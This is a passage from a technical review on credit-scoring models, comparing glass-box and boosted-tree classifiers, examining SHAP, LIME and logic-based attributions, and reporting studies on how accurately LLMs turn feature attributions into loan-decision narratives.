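Billa and colleagues ran a larger study, but compared glass-box models only with each other. They tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 classification datasets, and kept the models small, for example by limiting decision trees to six levels. The EBM ranked first in regression. In classification it had only a slight lead, and logistic regression, decision trees and most of the others performed about equally well. The researchers also tried to predict the best classifier from properties of the data such as its size, class balance and number of features, but mostly failed. A lender therefore has to test several glass-box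 models on its own records.

### Where logistic regression falls behind

Pratama and Tseng's credit study is a clear case of a readable model performing worse than a more complex one. They used 32,581 loan applications, of which about 22% ended in default, and kept 6,517 for testing. Their ensemble, described earlier, blends four boosted-tree models and a neural network. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the training data and treated every application scoring above it as a predicted default.

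| Model | ROC-AUC | Defaults caught, of 1,422 | Good applicants flagged, of 5,095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.866 | 949 | 570 |
| XGBoost | 0.936 | 1,012 | 22 |
| Random forest | 0.940 | 1,052 | 44 |
| Ensemble | 0.954 | 1,058 | 40 |

Logistic regression missed 63 more defaults than XGBoost and flagged 548 more good applicants, a difference large enough to matter to a lender. If a missed default costs ten times as much as turning away a good applicant, the errors cost about 813 units per thousand applications with logistic regression and 633 with XGBoost.

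This result is weaker evidence about glass-box models in general, because the study did not include an EBM. Logistic regression gives each numerical feature a straight-line effect and has no interactions unless someone adds them by hand. Pratama and Tseng suggest that trees do well on credit data because they work in steps, which suit features such as grade bands and debt-ratio thresholds. An EBM's curves are also made of steps, and its feature pairs allow some interactions, so it might well close much of the gap.

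A small comparison on other data provides some evidence for this. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce it from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that contains the EBM, so the figures come from the package's developers.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.907 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

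On the income data, XGBoost's ROC-AUC was 0.020 higher than logistic regression's, and the EBM closed that gap entirely. On the small heart-disease dataset, logistic regression did better than XGBoost. On the card-fraud data, the choice of model made little difference.

The gap in Pratama and Tseng's study may also be larger than most lenders would see. They describe the usual margin of tree ensembles over logistic regression in credit benchmarks as "material but not overwhelming". Their dataset is also unusually predictable. On the LendingClub loans, LightGBM reached only 0.73, which suggests those data held much less signal for any model to find.

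### Why a better ROC-AUC can change few decisions

The ensemble's ROC-AUC was 0.014 higher than the random forest's. This improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, since it was statistically significant (p = 0.016) even in a test that Pratama and Tseng designed to understate it. But at the chosen thresholds, the far more complicated ensemble caught only six more defaults among 1,422 and flagged four fewer good applicants. This saved less than 2%, whether a missed default cost five, ten or twenty times as much as a wrongly rejected applicant.

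ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks all the cases, but a lender acts on one cut-off. Reordering applicants on the same side of the cut-off can raise the ROC-AUC without changing any decision. Suppose five people apply for loans, three of them will default, and the lender rejects the two with the highest risk scores, both of whom would have defaulted. If a new model moves the third defaulter from the lowest score to the third highest, the ROC-AUC rises from 0.67 to 1, but the lender still rejects the same two people.

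| Model | Order from highest to lowest predicted risk | ROC-AUC | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | default, default, repay, repay, default | 0.67 | two who would default |
| B | default, default, default, repay, repay | 1.00 | two who would default |

Model B orders the applicants perfectly and model A doesn't, yet the lender makes equally good decisions with either.

Model B becomes more valuable if the lender can move the cut-off. The lender could then reject three people instead of two and avoid every default without losing a good customer, which is impossible with model A. Pratama and Tseng make the same point about their ensemble. The F1 score treats precision and recall as equally important, but a lender usually loses far more on a default than on a lost customer, so a lender that set the threshold by cost might get more out of the ensemble's better ordering. Pratama and Tseng conclude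 that choosing the threshold properly would probably save more money than searching for a better model.

A gap of 0.001 or 0.002 in ROC-AUC between an EBM and boosted trees may not change any decision the lender cares about. To find out, the lender can run both models on past cases, set each threshold by cost, and count the decisions that differ. OCBC can investigate only a tiny share of its cases, so only the ordering near the top of the list matters.

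### Are boosted trees still the most accurate choice?

Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks such as TabPFN-3.5, now beat boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Developers train most of them on very large numbers of synthetic tables, each generated from a random network of causes and effects. A lender gives the model labelled rows and new cases together, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass, without prior training on the lender's own data.

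Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, describes an earlier version in *TabPFN-3* (2026). The company reports that TabPFN-3 beats tuned blends of CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost in at least 80% of comparisons on TabArena. It also reports that TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours in tests on 13 datasets with 100,000 to 1 million rows, but the company chose those datasets itself. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) presents a competing model from Google Research and gives it a classification rating of 1,769 on TabArena, against 1,642 for TabPFN-3.

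Cheng, Gao and colleagues also develop a foundation model, TabAbax, but the leaderboards they reproduce include all its competitors and place it behind many of them. Their figures for TabFM and TabPFN-3 are within 20 points of Kong and colleagues' figures. They also report results from BeyondArena, a newer benchmark that includes harder tests, such as training on earlier data to predict later cases. The two benchmarks use different reference points, so only the gaps within a column are meaningful.

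| Model | TabArena, classification | BeyondArena, classification |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 1,929 | 1,288 |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,920 | 1,405 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,845 | 1,377 |
| TabFM | 1,778 | 1,295 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,626 | 1,233 |
| LightGBM | 1,416 | 1,143 |
| XGBoost | 1,365 | 1,109 |

According to these ratings, TabPFN-3 should beat LightGBM in about 77% of comparisons on TabArena but only 63% on BeyondArena. For TabPFN-3.5, the figures are 92% and 79%. A bank learns from old loans and scores new ones, which is closer to BeyondArena's harder tests, so the smaller advantage is probably the better guide.

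On TabArena, the best foundation models improve on LightGBM by more than LightGBM improves on an EBM. The improvability figures imply that TabPFN-3's error is about 6% below LightGBM's, and Kumo-Tabular's about 15% below. A lender that rejects an EBM because boosted trees are slightly more accurate should, by the same reasoning, also consider a foundation model.

There are good reasons to stay with boosted trees. They run on cheap hardware, TreeSHAP computes their attributions quickly, and banks already know how to validate them. Foundation models also have table-size limits. Prior Labs has validated TabPFN-3 on tables of up to 1 million rows with 200 features, or 100,000 rows with 2,000 features. Google trained TabFM on tables of no more than 16,384 rows, far fewer than many lenders have.

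Slow explanations are becoming less of an obstacle. Software has to estimate these networks' SHAP values through repeated queries, as it does with an LLM, but Prior Labs says this takes about one second per case for TabPFN-3, even with 200,000 training rows and 500 features. That is easily fast enough for a bank that explains a hundred alerts a week.

A lender can also try to keep a foundation model's accuracy in a simpler model through distillation, which means training the simpler model to imitate the stronger one. The simpler model learns to reproduce the probability that the foundation model predicts for each row, either alongside the original labels or instead of them. Prior Labs offers software that distils TabPFN-3 into a boosted-tree-style ensemble or a small neural network for a single dataset. It suggests this for systems that need an answer in under a millisecond and for firms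 whose regulators require a familiar type of model. The company says the result keeps most of the accuracy, but *TabPFN-3* gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of the advantage over ordinary boosted trees remains.

The explainer can treat a distilled tree model like any other tree model. The trees produce the decision, so attributions should describe the trees, and the foundation model matters only as the source of their training targets. An EBM could in principle be distilled from a foundation model in the same way, and comparing it with the distilled trees would show how much of the extra accuracy requires a model that people cannot read.

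## What do feature attributions say about a boosted-tree prediction?

When an LLM translates feature attributions into a narrative, the narrative can be no more faithful to the classifier than the attributions are. If they overstate income's role in the score, an LLM that reports them accurately will still mislead the applicant about income. SHAP values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and an average score. But when features are correlated, several defensible ways of dividing that difference among them can give noticeably different values. SHAP values also don't show which features were enough to settle the decision, or what would happen if the applicant earned more.

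### Dividing a score among features

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, in which players earn something together and have to divide it. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". This is how much the total rises when the player joins, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time.

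Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP for a version of this method that explains models. The players are the features, and the total is the model's score. For a model with M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the average score for someone about whom we know only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in that average from also learning feature i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

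The two-tree loan model has only two features, so there are only two orders to average. Suppose the four types of applicant (high or low amount, high or low income) are equally common. For the applicant who wants a large loan on a low income, the averages are:

| What we know | Average score (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.6 |
| The amount is high | 0.6 |
| The income is low | −0.4 |
| Both | 1.0 |

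If we learn the amount first, it raises the score by 1.2, and income then adds 0.4. If we learn income first, it adds 0.2, and the amount then adds 1.4. Each feature's SHAP value is its average over the two orders, 1.3 for the amount and 0.3 for income. They sum to 1.6, the gap between this applicant's score of 1.0 and the baseline of −0.6.

These numbers are in log-odds, the default unit in the SHAP software for an XGBoost classifier. The software can also use probabilities, in which case the baseline is a 39% chance of default, the high amount adds 27 percentage points and the low income adds 7, which gives the 73% that the lender sees. If a prompt lists "+1.3" without a unit, the LLM has to infer what the number means.

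Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values because, for a given v, no other way of dividing the score has all three of these desirable properties: the values add up to the score minus the baseline, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's Shapley value never falls when the model changes to make that feature matter more. Some older methods lack the last property, called consistency.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use two small trees that predict the risk of a disease to show that an older attribution method can give a feature less credit when it matters more. In the first tree, the risk is 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The second tree is the same except that a cough always adds 10. The older method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the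 change in the average predicted risk at its split. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives the cough 40 in the first tree but only 25 in the second, because the second tree tests for the cough first. The cough's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

The researchers also showed the first tree to 34 people online and asked them to divide the patient's extra risk between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives. This is reassuring for a simple case, but it doesn't show what people would want when features are correlated.

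### How TreeSHAP avoids trying every subset

The formula sums over every subset of the other features. OCBC's model has about 280 features, which form roughly 2 × 10⁸⁴ subsets, too many for any computer to list. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute the same answer.

The SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of the SHAP values of the separate trees. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) uses this additivity to reduce the problem to one tree at a time. In the loan model, tree 1 uses only the amount, which gets 1.0. Tree 2 adds 0.8 only when the amount is high and the income is low, so the two features share its effect equally and get 0.3 each. The totals are 1.3 for the amount and 0.3 for the income, as before.

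Within one tree, only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a case reaches that leaf. A path in an eight-level tree tests at most eight features, so the other 272 in OCBC's model would make no difference to that leaf. As TreeSHAP moves down the tree, it keeps a running total of how much weight flows into each branch from subsets of each size, so it doesn't have to list every combination of the features on the path. It separates the sizes because the formula weights a subset by its size. At each leaf, it multiplies these totals by the leaf's value and credits the features on the path.

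For M features and T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the running time grows with T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2ᴹ. Lundberg and colleagues report that a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. This adds little delay in a system where the LLM takes about six seconds to write the narrative.

### Correlated features have more than one SHAP value

The example assumed that people on low incomes ask for large loans no more often than anyone else. Suppose instead that they ask for them more often, so that 40% of all applicants have a low income and want a large loan, 40% have a high income and want a small loan, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. The baseline becomes −0.48. The model and the applicant have not changed, but there are now two ways to compute the average score when we know the loan amount but not the income.

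When we know the loan is large but not the applicant's income, the interventional method averages the model's output over the incomes of all applicants, half of whom have low incomes, and gets 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The conditional method averages only over the incomes of applicants who ask for large loans, 80% of whom have low incomes, and gets 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. When we know the income but not the loan amount, the interventional average is −0.4 and the conditional average is 0.44.

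TreeSHAP offers the interventional method, which requires the developer to supply a sample of background cases. It also has a path-dependent option that needs no background data. When a tree tests an unknown feature, this option follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went down it. This is meant to estimate the conditional averages, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes the estimate as imperfect, because the weights come from all the training rows at that point in the tree, including rows that differ from the applicant on known features.

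| Method | Amount | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| Conditional | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Path-dependent, if tree 2 tests the amount first | 1.36 | 0.12 |
| Path-dependent, if tree 2 tests the income first | 1.12 | 0.36 |

Every row adds up to 1.48, the gap between 1.0 and −0.48, so the usual check on the sum does not distinguish the methods. The amount counts about five times as much as income under the interventional method, but less than twice as much under the conditional method. The path-dependent values match neither, and they differ between two versions of tree 2 that give the same output for every applicant.

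Since version 0.47, the software has by default used the interventional method if the developer supplies background cases and the path-dependent method otherwise. A developer can therefore switch methods without noticing by leaving out one argument, and this could change which reasons reach the LLM.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that whether a translator should rely on interventional or conditional values depends on the purpose. A loan applicant wants to know why the model gave a particular score, and in the paper's lending example interventional values were the better guide to changing the prediction. A biologist who uses a model to discover which genes matter is interested in the data, and there the conditional method found more of the true features when the model used few of them. By this argument, the interventional method suits a narrative meant to report what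 drove the classifier.

The conditional method has a defect for that purpose, because it can credit a feature that the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a model that returns its first input. If a second input is correlated with the first, it also gets some of the credit. In the loan model, 0.30 of the 0.54 that the conditional method gives to income comes from tree 1, which has no split on income. Income gets this credit only because a low income makes a large loan more likely.

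Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't take as input, which is sometimes what an investigator wants. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, in which a lender uses where people live as a stand-in for race. Conditional values could reveal that such a model is in effect using race, while the interventional value for race would be zero.

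Interventional averaging has a different weakness. It tests the model on combinations of features that may hardly ever occur, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that many of these artificial cases can lie far outside the training data, where the model's output is unreliable. Pratama and Tseng note that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that behaves differently on unrealistic inputs. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) proposes averaging attributions over many different models as a remedy. This smooths out the quirks of each model, but a lender needs to explain the specific model that scored the applicant, including its quirks.

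### Disagreement between SHAP and LIME

LIME is another common way to compute attributions. It makes many altered copies of a case and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the features to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the attributions. LIME is fast and works on any model, but the copies are random, so a second run can give different weights. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values.

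Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on their credit ensemble. They ranked its 17 input columns by average importance, using SHAP values for 100 applicants and LIME weights for 50. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but the order of those eight was only weakly related (a Kendall correlation of 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). With so few features, this correlation could easily be due to chance. Only one feature was in both top threes. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owns a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

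The disagreement doesn't prove either method wrong, because LIME describes how the model behaves near one applicant, while SHAP compares that applicant with an average one. Pratama and Tseng's system averages the two sets of scores and passes the top four features to the LLM, though they admit that the average of two conflicting rankings isn't a consensus. In this system, the choice of attribution method affected the ranking more than the choice of model did. Any two of the five component models shared 8.6 of their top ten features on average, with a correlation of 0.78 between their orders, which is much closer agreement than LIME and SHAP showed.

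The top four features accounted for an average of 72.3% of the total size of an applicant's attributions, so more than a quarter of that total never reached the LLM. It typically took six features to reach 80%.

Pratama and Tseng also checked how often each feature's attribution had the same sign. The loan's share of income kept its most common sign for 79% of applicants and loan grade for 76%, but income did so for only 53%, which they compare to a coin flip. They conclude that the direction of income's effect is unstable. But even a perfectly regular model would produce both signs, because SHAP values are relative to an average applicant, and about half of applicants earn less than the typical income and half earn more. The loan model is an example when its four types are again equally common.

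| Amount | Income | SHAP value of amount | SHAP value of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| High | High | +1.1 | −0.3 |
| Low | Low | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| Low | High | −1.1 | −0.1 |

Income has a positive attribution for exactly half of these applicants, yet a low income always gets a positive attribution and a high income a negative one. A better test would check whether applicants with similar incomes get the same sign. Some of the sign changes in the credit ensemble probably come from interactions, since Pratama and Tseng found that income could raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the loan. Either way, the explainer has to take the direction of income's effect from each applicant's own attributions, not from a general rule.

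### Loan grade and past defaults

Pratama and Tseng trained a logistic regression for comparison, and a past default and a high interest rate were among its three strongest signs of risk. In their ensemble, interest rate ranked twelfth of 17 features and past default ranked sixteenth, with an average attribution of 0.002. Loan grade, a rating from A to G, ranked second with 0.077.

Pratama and Tseng explain the difference by noting that the grade already reflects the applicant's credit history, so a model that can use the grade gains little from a separate record of past defaults. A narrative based on the ensemble's attributions would mention the poor grade to a refused applicant but omit the default that helped lower it. They say that such a narrative may be accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision.

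No choice of averaging method fully solves this. Interventional values compare the applicant with someone who has the same grade but no past default, although without the default the grade would probably have been better. Conditional values would move some credit from the grade to the default, but they would do the same for any other feature merely correlated with the grade. To separate the two cases, someone has to specify which features influence which others, which the classifier does not contain.

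Attributions are even further from showing what causes people to default. In the LendingClub test, a higher interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment, but this does not mean that charging borrowers more would help them repay.

The sign of a SHAP value does not reliably show which way the score would move if the feature changed. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score is x₁ − x₂², and a person for whom x₂ is 4. Any increase in x₂ lowers this person's score. If other people's values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of x₂² is 13, and the SHAP value of x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the SHAP value is +12. In the second case, a person who increased x₂ because its SHAP value was positive would lower their score. An explainer should therefore not turn "your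 income raised your risk" into "earn more and your risk will fall" without running the classifier on the changed application.

### Do Shapley values measure the right thing?

In the third row of the table above, a low income gets +0.1, even though an applicant who wants a small loan scores −1.8 whatever their income. The +0.1 comes from the joining order in which we learn the income before the amount. When we know only the income, a low income raises the average score because the loan might still be large.

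Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, consider this kind of result a serious flaw. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. In one of their examples, a tree has two yes-or-no features. If feature 1 is "yes", the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. If feature 1 is "no", the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". When both are "yes", feature 1 guarantees the output on its own, so only feature 1 is relevant. But if all four combinations are equally common, feature 1 gets a SHAP value of 0 and feature 2 gets 0.25, the whole gap between the output and the average of 0.75. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP value.

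The arithmetic in these examples is correct. Learning feature 1 first raises the expected output by 0.25, learning it second lowers it by 0.25, and the two cancel. SHAP values measure how far each feature moved the output from an average, not which features guarantee that output. This distinction does not help the reader of a narrative much, because nearly anyone told that a low income raised the risk of a small loan would assume that a higher income would have reduced it, which is false in the loan model.

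The objection is to v, the average score for a partly known case. Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but propose a different v, based on whether the known features guarantee the prediction. In the simplest version of that idea, v is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Feature 1 in the example would then get all the credit and feature 2 none.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) makes two other criticisms. One is that equally good models can have different explanations. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four features, trained five kinds of model that all predicted the scores accurately, and compared the average sizes of their SHAP values. All five ranked credit inquiries first and length of credit history second, but two reversed the order of the other features, delinquencies and credit utilisation, whose true importance was almost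 equal (24 and 25).

For Li, a faithful explanation matches the true relationships in the data, so these differences count as errors. A translator only has to explain one classifier. If two accurate models use the features differently, their attributions should differ too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) gives a reason to expect such differences. In a tree model, the SHAP value of one feature can depend on the value of another, which is impossible in a linear model.

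Li's other criticism, that a single number per feature cannot express a condition, is harder to answer. The 0.3 for the applicant's low income does not show that income matters only for large loans, which may be the most useful thing to know about this model. Lundberg and colleagues partly addressed this by extending SHAP to compute interaction values. These would show that 0.2 of the applicant's score comes from the combination of loan amount and income, and a developer could include them in the prompt.

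Supporters of SHAP can also point to practical results. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a boosted-tree model, trained on a hospital's records, that predicts how long operations will take. As a test, the paper swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but a plot of how much the room feature contributed to the error showed when it began. Similar plots revealed a real fault in the hospital's record system that nobody had noticed. These results strongly support using SHAP to monitor a model. They are weaker evidence for narratives, because a monitoring plot only has to change visibly when something breaks, while a narrative has to be right about one person.

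### Logic-based explanations

The critics' main alternative is to find a set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of this kind, meaning that removing any feature would lose the guarantee. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (Chagas, Viana and colleagues, 2026) computes such explanations for XGBoost with a solver, a program that checks whether any input satisfies a set of logical conditions.

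1. Write the case as a list of conditions, such as "the amount is high" and "the income is low".
2. Write every path through every tree as an if-then rule that gives the tree's output.
3. Add the condition that the outputs sum to the opposite class.
4. Remove one of the case's conditions and have the solver search for an input that satisfies everything else. If there is none, the removed feature was not needed and stays out. If there is one, put the condition back. Repeat for each feature.

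Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 50%, which is a score above 0. For the applicant with the large loan and the low income, if we drop the condition on income, the score can be 1.0 or 0.2. Both mean refusal, so the explanation doesn't need income. If we then drop the condition on the amount, the score could be −1.8, which is below the threshold, so the explanation is the high amount alone.

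The SHAP value of 0.3 for income still describes the score correctly. Income raised the predicted risk from 55% to 73%, but the lender would have refused the applicant at either figure. If the lender moved the cut-off to 60%, the explanation would need both features, since an applicant with a large loan and a high income would then be accepted. The SHAP values would be the same at both cut-offs because they describe only the score.

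*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that an abductive explanation for boosted trees guarantees only the predicted class. The high amount therefore guarantees refusal at the 50% cut-off, but doesn't determine how confident the model is.

Chagas and colleagues tested the method on 120 patients with heart damage from a parasitic infection, 19 of whom had died suddenly. Their XGBoost model used 20 features. For each explanation, they created 100 artificial patients with the same values for the listed features and random values for the rest, then counted how many kept the same class. They compared the results with LIME and with Anchors, which samples randomly to look for a short rule that usually fixes the prediction. Each cell shows the figure for high-risk patients first, then the figure for low-risk patients.

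| Method | Features in the explanation | Artificial patients who kept the class | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-based | 3.9 / 6.3 | 100% / 100% | 0.32 / 0.38 |
| LIME | 10 / 10 | 97.8% / 98.8% | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Anchors | 3.6 / 2.0 | 74.3% / 84.7% | 0.88 / 0.88 |

The test favours the logic-based method because it measures a property that this method guarantees and that LIME is not designed to provide. LIME's high scores are also less impressive because its explanations always used ten features, half of those in the model. The result for Anchors is more informative, because Anchors is designed to find rules that fix the prediction. For high-risk patients, about a quarter of the artificial cases were counterexamples to those rules.

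It is unclear whether a bank could use the method on a large model. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that finding abductive explanations is easy for a single tree but NP-hard for tree ensembles, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A run time of a third of a second on a model with 20 features is little indication of the run time on one with 280. The explanations might also become too long to be useful, because when dozens of features influence a prediction, it may take dozens of them to guarantee it. A decision can also have several minimal explanations, and the order in which features are removed determines which one the reader gets.

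A logic-based explanation doesn't give the sign or size of each feature's contribution either. From "the amount is high", a translator could write that the amount alone was enough for a refusal, but not how much it added to the risk or whether income also raised the risk. A lender that wanted its narratives to cover both sufficiency and contributions would have to give the explainer both the minimal set and the SHAP values.

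## Do the written reasons match the features that drove the decision?

An LLM that receives the feature attributions reports most of them correctly, but the error rate varies widely between models. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) found that the best of five LLMs gave the wrong direction for about 1% of features, while the two smallest did so for about a quarter. An LLM that does not receive the attributions names the classifier's main features only slightly more often than it would by chance. Errors are most common where an attribution sounds wrong or does not fit the decision, and as a result some groups of applicants get more false reasons than others.

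### How researchers score a narrative

Most studies use three scores, each of which is the share of features that the narrative gets right. Rank accuracy covers the order of importance, sign accuracy covers whether a feature raised or lowered the score, and value accuracy covers the feature's own value, such as an income of 30,000. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, compute all three as

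accuracy = c / (n − m)

where n is the number of features the narrative should cover, c is the number it gets right, and m is the number for which it contains nothing to check. A simpler measure, top-K overlap, is the share of the K features with the largest attributions that also appear among the explainer's first K. It ignores both order and direction.

The two-tree loan model, which is small enough to score by hand, predicts a 55% risk for the applicant who has a high income and wants a large loan. A lender with a 50% cut-off therefore refuses. The SHAP values are +1.1 for the amount and −0.3 for the income. Suppose the explainer writes: "We refused this application mainly because of the applicant's modest income. The large amount requested also raised the risk."

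| Feature | Attributions | Narrative | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | first, raises risk, high | second, raises risk, large | wrong | right | right |
| Income | second, lowers risk, high | first, raises risk, modest | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Rank accuracy is 0 out of 2, and sign and value accuracy are each 1 out of 2. The top-two overlap is 2 out of 2, although the narrative gives this applicant a false main reason. Rank accuracy penalizes small mistakes heavily, because swapping two features always counts as two errors. Value accuracy can be higher when the narrative is vaguer. If the narrative had said "the applicant's income" without "modest", there would be no income value to check, and value accuracy would rise to 1 out of 1.

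Scoring thousands of narratives this way takes too long, so researchers use a second LLM to read each narrative and list the rank, sign and value it gives for every feature. A short program then compares the list with the attributions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested their second LLM on 60 narratives that an LLM had written from scrambled SHAP values. It flagged all 60, and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct narratives written by people. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of their second LLM's lists by hand and found 94 fully correct.

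The scores treat the attributions as correct, even though correlated features can have more than one defensible SHAP value. They also leave out the background reasoning that LLMs tend to add, such as "a modest income leaves little room for repayments", which the attributions can neither confirm nor refute.

### With and without the attributions

Geng and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of translators and autonomous explainers. They gave both tasks to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two classifiers, XGBoost and a logistic regression. Their sample of 500 LendingClub loans was split equally among four groups: defaults the classifier predicted, defaults it missed, repaid loans it got right and repaid loans it wrongly flagged.

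As translators, the LLMs copied the ranking of all 24 features perfectly in 2,999 of 3,000 outputs. In the other output, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "Years" to "Months" in the feature name "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years".

This test checked only whether the LLMs copied the list of features, not whether their prose was accurate. The prompt contained no signed numbers, so the LLMs could not get the direction of a feature's effect wrong. It also contained no borrower details, so there was little to lead them away from the list. Geng and colleagues point out that they did not shuffle the ranking or add decoy features. Doing so in a prompt that also included the borrower's details would show whether an LLM follows a ranking that conflicts with what it would infer from those details.

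As autonomous explainers, the same LLMs had to name the four most important features without seeing the ranking. The table shows the average overlap between their picks and the true top four. Picking four of the 24 features at random would give an average overlap of 4/24, or 0.17.

| LLM | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples |
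|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Without examples, the LLM found fewer than one of the four features on average, even in the best result for XGBoost. None of the 1,496 usable answers contained all four. With two examples, 5 of 1,500 did. Three of the scores without examples are well below what random guessing would produce. These LLMs seem to have consistently selected certain features as important in lending, and those differed from the ones these classifiers had learned to use.

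The gain from examples may also depend little on the individual borrower. Annual income and loan purpose were among the top four features in both XGBoost examples, so an LLM could raise its score by naming those two every time. The examples were also extreme cases, and one shown for the logistic regression had a recorded annual income of 6,000,000.

The scores are too harsh on near-duplicate features. The 24 features include several of these, such as loan grade and loan sub-grade, or the top and bottom of the borrower's credit-score range. An LLM that names the grade when the attributions list the sub-grade gets no credit, although few applicants would care about the difference. Scoring related features as a group would raise the overlap by an unknown amount.

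Geng and colleagues did not ask for the direction of each feature's effect, but two other studies suggest that LLMs are poor at guessing that too. In the kidney-injury test by Dasula and colleagues, the LLM and XGBoost agreed on the direction of 60% of features when the prompt left out XGBoost's attributions, and 99.9% when it included them. AlMarri and colleagues compared the SHAP values of small LLMs with those of LightGBM on financial data, and the directions matched only 50% to 60% of the time. In both studies the LLMs were making or explaining their own predictions, so the figures are only indirect evidence about LLMs that explain another model's predictions. Still, an LLM that relied on its own judgment would get the direction of many of LightGBM's features wrong.

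### Inferring the reasons from examples

Kroeger, Ley and colleagues were much more optimistic about autonomous explainers in an earlier study, *In-Context Explainers* (2023). They concluded that LLMs can explain other models about as faithfully as established attribution methods. They mainly used GPT-4 and gave it more than a single case to work with. In one type of prompt, they included 16 slightly altered copies of the case, each with the classifier's output, and asked which features mattered most. In another, they included a handful of other cases with explanations from an existing method such as LIME, and asked the LLM to explain a new case in the same format. Four such examples were enough for it to imitate the method closely.

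The study's classifiers for tabular data were logistic regressions and neural networks, with no boosted trees. For the logistic regressions, the correct answer was the order of the model's coefficients. That order is the same for every person, so an LLM could get it right by repeating what was in the examples. SHAP did worse than the LLM on this measure, probably because a SHAP value also depends on how far a person's own value is from the average. Some of the datasets were very small. One had four features, so a random choice of three would on average include 75% of the true top three.

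For the neural networks, Kroeger and colleagues tested the explanations on the classifier itself. They added small random changes to the features listed as important in the explanation and measured how much the prediction changed, then did the same with the remaining features. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change a lot in the first test and little in the second. This method doesn't assume that SHAP is right, but it would work less well for boosted trees because a tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a split point. A small change to an important feature may therefore have no effect.

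The two studies also differ in how much general knowledge the LLM could use. Kroeger and colleagues labelled the features A, B, C and so on, so GPT-4 had only the numbers to work with. Geng and colleagues used the real feature names and told the LLM to act as a credit analyst, which encourages it to answer from what it already knows about lending.

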